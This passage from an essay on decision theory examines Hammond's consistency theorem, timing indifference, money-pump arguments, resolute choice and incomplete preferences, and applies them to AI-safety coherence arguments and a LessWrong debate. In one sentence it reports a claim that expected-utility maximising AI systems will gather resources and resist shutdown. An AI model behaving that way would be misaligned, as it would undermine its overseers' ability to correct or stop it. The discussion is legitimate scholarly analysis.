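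Hammond's consequentialism therefore contains timing indifference. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, makes this explicit by multiplying the probabilities along each path to get a single final lottery, so two trees with the same final lotteries count as offering the same consequences. He and Horst Zank, in *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, likewise derive dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of sequential choices from one consequentialist hypothesis. In both Hammond's results and those of Chew and Epstein, consistency leads to expected utility once the timing of information makes no difference.

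In Hammond's framework, consistency itself excludes very little, and most of the restrictions on behaviour come from consequentialism. Consistency in the 2022 paper concerns what the agent does at each point, whatever it had planned, so actual behaviour is consistent by construction even when plans change.

Hammond supports it with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the buyer is inclined to buy the radio because the extra cost looks small beside the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Most people would agree that he was about to make a mistake, since the result is the same whether he buys the radio with the car or later.

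The example is less persuasive for the student in France, because a month of not knowing may be unpleasant in itself. A defender of consequentialism can count the month of waiting as part of the consequence, so the two trees no longer offer the same consequences. But the unrestricted domain then includes trees in which the student learns the result immediately and still has the consequence "waited a month to find out". It is hard to say what choosing between such trees would mean. Hammond does not claim that his theorem really justifies expected utility. He takes it as a challenge to its critics to explain how an agent should make decisions in sequence.

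### Can an agent have all three?

Expected utility is restrictive in a way that matters a good deal in economics, because one utility function has to describe both the agent's attitude to risk and its willingness to shift consumption between dates. In the usual version, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures that willingness, is one divided by relative risk aversion. An agent with a risk aversion of 10 must have an elasticity of 0.1, even if it would save more for a slightly better return.

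Kubler and colleagues describe a conflict between time consistency, timing indifference and separate attitudes to time and risk. When the agent may face any plan at all, the standard models cannot combine them:

| Model | Time consistent? | Indifferent to timing? | Separate attitudes to time and risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epstein–Zin | Yes | Only when it reduces to expected utility | Not fully |
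| Certainty equivalents for each date | Only for some plans | Yes | Yes |

Separation is incomplete in the Epstein–Zin model because raising risk aversion also strengthens the preference for early information. If such an agent saves more, an economist cannot tell whether risk aversion or the preference for early information is responsible. Agent 1 in the market example had preferences of the type in the last row, which Larry Selden and Ivar Stux proposed in 1978.

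Kubler and colleagues found when that model can have all three properties. Their consumer divides wealth between spending and a portfolio of assets, and has power-function attitudes to time and risk. The consumer's choices are time consistent if and only if the best available portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return at every point the consumer might reach on a given date, though this return can differ between dates. For example, if the return will be 3% next year after either a boom or a slump, the consumer will save the same fraction of wealth in both cases, and so learns nothing that would justify changing the plan.

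Under this condition, the consumer makes the same choices as an Epstein–Zin consumer with the same attitudes to time and risk, but the two value early information differently. With an elasticity of 1.5, a risk aversion of 10 and consumption growth that is independent across years, the Epstein–Zin consumer would give up about 9.5% of consumption for early information, while the other would give up nothing. This difference cannot be inferred from their saving and investment choices, because no plan that satisfies the condition has all its risk resolved early.

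Real returns do not satisfy the condition exactly, so Kubler and colleagues measured how much the consumer loses by anticipating its changes of mind instead of following its original plan. With an elasticity of 0.5, a risk aversion of 5 and a 30-year horizon, the loss stayed below about 0.5% when the risk-free rate swung between −10% and 10%, but could reach about 8% when the rate swung between −30% and 30%. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 15 years raised the loss considerably, but lengthening it from 60 to 90 years made little difference.

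The losses of about 1% and 4% mentioned earlier come from a two-state model that other economists had fitted to historical returns, with a risk aversion of 10. The 1% loss is for an elasticity of 0.75, near the top of the 0.5 to 0.8 range found in a recent study of consumers' expectations. The 4% loss is for an elasticity of 1.5, which many asset-pricing models use, though the detailed results put that loss at about 7%. Kubler and colleagues acknowledge that two states are too few to be realistic.

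## What does the theorem mean for arguments that rational agents must be coherent?

The theorem weakens these arguments, because an agent can keep to its plans without maximising expected utility. Deriving expected utility from consistency also requires assuming that the agent does not care when uncertainty resolves. People on both sides of the debate about AI tend to overlook that assumption.

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have used a coherence argument to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will accept each trade in a series, called a money pump, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. They conclude that a capable system will maximise expected utility, because it will avoid such losses. Some of them also infer that such a system will gather resources and resist shutdown.

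The theorem most often cited in support of these arguments is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. They proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness (it can compare any two options), transitivity, continuity and independence. The theorem does not show that violating an axiom exposes an agent to exploitation. To show that, one must describe the trades that would exploit the agent and defend the assumptions behind them.

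*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who study AI should give up expected utility altogether. Neither the post nor the replies mention Johnsen and Donaldson, but they discuss the same conditions.

### A pump for the pessimistic agent

The pessimistic agent from the coin-toss example squares probabilities. If it values plans by the final probability of each payoff, it does not keep to its plans, and a trader can exploit this.

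Suppose the agent will get 30 if a fair coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, a plan it values at 47.5. The trader offers, for a fee of 8, to replace the 30 with gamble A, which pays 100 or 0 on a second toss. The new plan is worth 56.25 to the agent, or 48.25 after the fee, so it accepts. If the first toss lands heads, gamble A is worth only 25 to the agent, so it pays another 4 to get the 30 back.

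| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 | 100 |
| After paying 8 for gamble A | 92 or −8 | 92 |
| After paying 4 to change back | 18 | 92 |

However the coin lands, the agent is worse off than if it had refused to trade.

### Foreseeing the switch

This pump works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent would foresee that buying gamble A leads to 18 on heads and 92 on tails. It values that plan at 36.5, so it would keep its original plan.

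*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) explains a different pump that works on agents with foresight. Suppose the agent already holds gamble A on heads and 100 on tails, and knows that after heads it will be able to swap the gamble for 30 at no charge. It foresees that it will swap, so its position is worth only 47.5 to it. The trader offers to withdraw the swap for a fee of 8. The agent accepts, because its position with gamble A kept is worth 48.25 even after the fee. But it could have kept gamble A for free by turning down the swap, so it ends up 8 worse off in every case.

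The LessWrong post originally described sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author added a correction. Another commenter tried to show that a trader could take unlimited sums from such an agent by repeatedly changing the terms of a deal. That scheme requires the agent to be wrong about the next offer every time, and an agent that keeps being wrong will lose money whatever its preferences are.

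In the replies, the post's author says that a sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent by construction, because it does what it planned. That is true of its behaviour, but the 1985 condition concerns preferences, and this agent's preferences still conflict: before the toss it would rather keep gamble A, and after heads it would rather have 30. Foresight lets it plan around the conflict, at a cost of up to 8.75.

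### Keeping to the plan

The agent could avoid both pumps by sticking with gamble A after heads. One way to do this is to have preferences that still depend on the branch that did not occur. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends such preferences. He regards a risk the agent has run as something it has consumed, so the risk can still affect what the agent wants. The 1985 theorem allows preferences to depend on past consumption but not on unrealised alternatives, and Machina in effect moves risk from the second category to the first.

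His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once one child has won the toss, she wants that child to have the treat, because the other had a fair chance. Critics reply that getting a treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. If so, the mother cares about what happened, including how she decided, and the example does not show that unrealised outcomes matter in themselves.

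The pessimistic agent has no such concern for fairness, so the approach looks stranger in its case. After heads, its choice between gamble A and 30 would depend on what tails would have paid. It would take the gamble if that amount was more than 65, and the 30 if it was less.

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently later, if it were choosing afresh. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that this gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes its strategy. That moment is obvious in a simple model, but a real agent has no clear first decision.

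Thornley raised a more basic objection, which he credits to Gustafsson. If the agent still prefers 30 after heads, taking the gamble means acting against its preference. If it has changed its preference to fit the plan, it has escaped the pump by giving up the preferences that the argument was about. The original plan may have been a good reason to intend to take the gamble, but it was attractive because it combined the gamble with a possible 100 on tails, and after heads the agent can no longer get that combination.

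The philosopher Johanna Thoma answers this objection in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) by asking what the agent's ends are. Her example is Frieda, who pays a small amount to commit herself to a gamble she could have taken for free.

Suppose first that Frieda values gambles in their own right, not just for their outcomes. If her ends concern the gambles now open to her, she does nothing wrong by switching. If they concern the gambles she faced at the start, she should keep to her plan. Hammond's argument requires her to meet both standards at once, and Thoma finds no single account of her ends that justifies this.

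Now suppose Frieda cares only about outcomes. Paying to bind herself is then a clear mistake, because it leaves her with less in every state. But her preference between gambles is now just one reasonable way of pursuing money and no longer an end in itself, so she can act against it without being irrational. Thoma compares her to a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and could reasonably either give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100 or refuse. By the same reasoning, the pessimistic agent could reasonably take gamble A after heads, since its average payoff is 50.

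This answers Gustafsson's objection for agents that care only about outcomes. It also makes those agents harder to predict, because their preferences at the moment of choice no longer determine what they do. That is a problem for a coherence argument meant to predict how AI systems will behave.

Wlodek Rabinowicz takes an intermediate view in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires an agent to be resolute, suggesting that rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole sequence. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational, comparing circular preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that an agent's present beliefs should match those it expects to hold later. If he is right, a money pump shows that an agent can lose money because of its preferences,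 which does not prove that those preferences are mistaken.

Another forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the pumps work only if the agent forgets its earlier choices. They actually require only that options the agent has lost do not affect how it ranks the ones it still has, so it may remember every trade. This requirement is close to the theorem's condition of independence from unrealised alternatives, extended from branches that chance ruled out to options that the agent gave up.

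### Paying not to know

The pessimistic agent can also avoid both pumps by valuing its plans stage by stage. It then prefers 30 to gamble A both before the toss and after heads, so it has no reason to buy the gamble in the first pump or pay to keep it in the second. It meets the 1985 condition without using foresight to manage a conflict or acting against its preferences.

However, the agent will pay to avoid information. Suppose it gets 100 if the first toss lands tails and gamble A if it lands heads, with no choice to make between tosses. This is worth 56.25 to the agent if it hears only the final result, but 43.75 if it hears the first toss before the second, so it would pay up to 12.5 to avoid hearing the first toss early. If it gets 100 unless three tosses in a row land heads, it would pay up to 18.75 to hear only the final result.

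The agent will even pay to avoid useful information. Suppose it could swap gamble A for 30 after hearing a report of heads. With the report and the swap, its position is worth 47.5, so it would still pay up to 8.75 to hear only the final result. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this, because it could always ignore the report.

A trader could make money by threatening to send reports, but this may not be exploitation. The sophisticated agent paid for a plan that it could have followed for free. The stage-by-stage agent pays to avoid the reports, which it could not do by turning down the swap. If it finds waiting between reports unpleasant, as a student might while waiting for exam results, it is buying something it values. If it wants only money, it loses the fee in every state and gains nothing. Time consistency does not settle which description fits, because the agent would make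 the same choices either way.

### Adopting expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids all these losses. In return, it must give up some preferences that many people find reasonable.

The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so no expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences.

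Gustafsson argues that these preferences are irrational, adapting an argument by Howard Raiffa. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two choices a person faces, and they must pay $1 to get the option they prefer. They will pay whichever choice they face. Before the toss, this gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the $1 they paid. If they refused to pay in either case, they would have the same chances and keep the dollar.

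The argument relies on a dominance principle that says one lottery is better than another if their probabilities match and every outcome of the first is better than the corresponding outcome of the second. This principle assumes timing indifference because it compares lotteries only by their final probabilities and outcomes, though it seems hard to deny. A person with Allais's preferences who values plans stage by stage would rank paying above refusing even before the toss, because paying gives them the option they prefer on each branch.

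Gustafsson defends, with fewer assumptions, a weak version of independence under which an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. But the stage-by-stage agent satisfies this when the mixture happens in a separate, earlier stage. For example, it prefers 30 to gamble A, and it prefers an even chance of 30 or 100 to an even chance of gamble A or 100. It also satisfies the strongest version of independence that Gustafsson considers.

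Thornley defends the people in Allais's example in another way. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million may be more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. If so, these are different outcomes, and the preferences do not violate independence. The post's author replies that anyone can save the axiom from any counterexample in this way, so it no longer rules anything out. One commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a cause and the person choosing never learns the result, which removes the disappointment. Thoma also wants limits on redescribing outcomes, because a theory with a separate outcome for every context gives little guidance on how to choose.

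### The missing premise in the AI debate

The LessWrong post summarises Hammond's result as "Dynamic consistency + Consequentialism → Independence" and defines consequentialism as choosing only on the basis of what is still possible. The implication is false under that definition, because the stage-by-stage agent keeps to its plans and considers only what is still possible, yet violates independence for single-draw lotteries. Hammond's definition is stronger because it also requires treating two trees with the same final lotteries as equivalent.

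The mistake matters because the post concludes that an agent who rejects independence must either be inconsistent or keep considering branches that did not occur. The post therefore relies on resolute choice and needs an answer to Gustafsson's objection, whereas the stage-by-stage agent needs neither.

A commenter defending independence came close to identifying the missing premise. They argued that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries must be worth the same as a single lottery with the same final chances, and called this equivalent to independence. This condition is timing indifference, and it is not equivalent to independence because the pessimistic agent that values plans by final probabilities accepts it and still violates independence.

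The post's main example, based on Ole Peters's work, is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. When each bet multiplies the agent's wealth, this usually means acting as if it maximised the expected logarithm of wealth. Commenters pointed out that this is a form of expected utility maximisation, so the agent would need no resolve to keep to its plan. The author replied that Peters's rule, unlike logarithmic utility, is risk-neutral when bets add or subtract fixed sums. Another commenter argued that the rule then cannot compare the two kinds of bet, which would violate completeness instead.

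The post also quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. His comment challenges independence from unrealised alternatives, which the 1985 theorem assumes.

Garrabrant is thinking of updateless agents, which choose a policy that covers every possible observation and follow it without coming to care only about the world they find themselves in. Suppose a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $100 on reaching the city. A traveller who considers only the options that remain would not pay after reaching the city, so the driver leaves them in the desert. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver rescues them.

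The example falls outside the theorem's framework, in which choices on one branch do not affect what is available on another. An updateless agent also need not give up expected utility. One commenter noted that such an agent may still maximise it when choosing among policies, and another recalled that an early account of updateless decision theory, from 2009, had agents choose policies this way.

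Another commenter asked whether, in a market full of AI agents, those that follow the independence axiom would gradually gain more resources. If they did, that would support the coherence argument without any claim about rationality. The replies suggested that the answer depends on how we measure success. Agents that maximise expected resources will do best on average, but a few very large wins can produce a high average while most of the agents go broke.

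### Preferences with gaps

The theorem cannot support the claim that a rational agent must have complete preferences, because it assumes them.

An agent has a gap in its preferences if it ranks neither of two options above the other, and a small improvement to one would not change that. Suppose an agent has a gap between a painting and a family album. It might swap the painting for the album, then pay a small fee to swap the album back for the painting. It would end up with what it started with, minus the fee, though neither trade went against its preferences.

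But the agent's preferences do not force it to make these trades. It can adopt the rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the painting, it would refuse to pay a fee to get it back. Unlike resolute choice, this rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it applies only to choices between options that the agent does not rank. The agent does have to take account of options it no longer has when it chooses, but its preferences need not depend on them.

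In 2020, Gustafsson doubted that arguments of this kind could establish completeness, though he has since argued that they can. His case for the stronger versions of independence assumes completeness, so it does not apply to an agent that can safely have gaps in its preferences.
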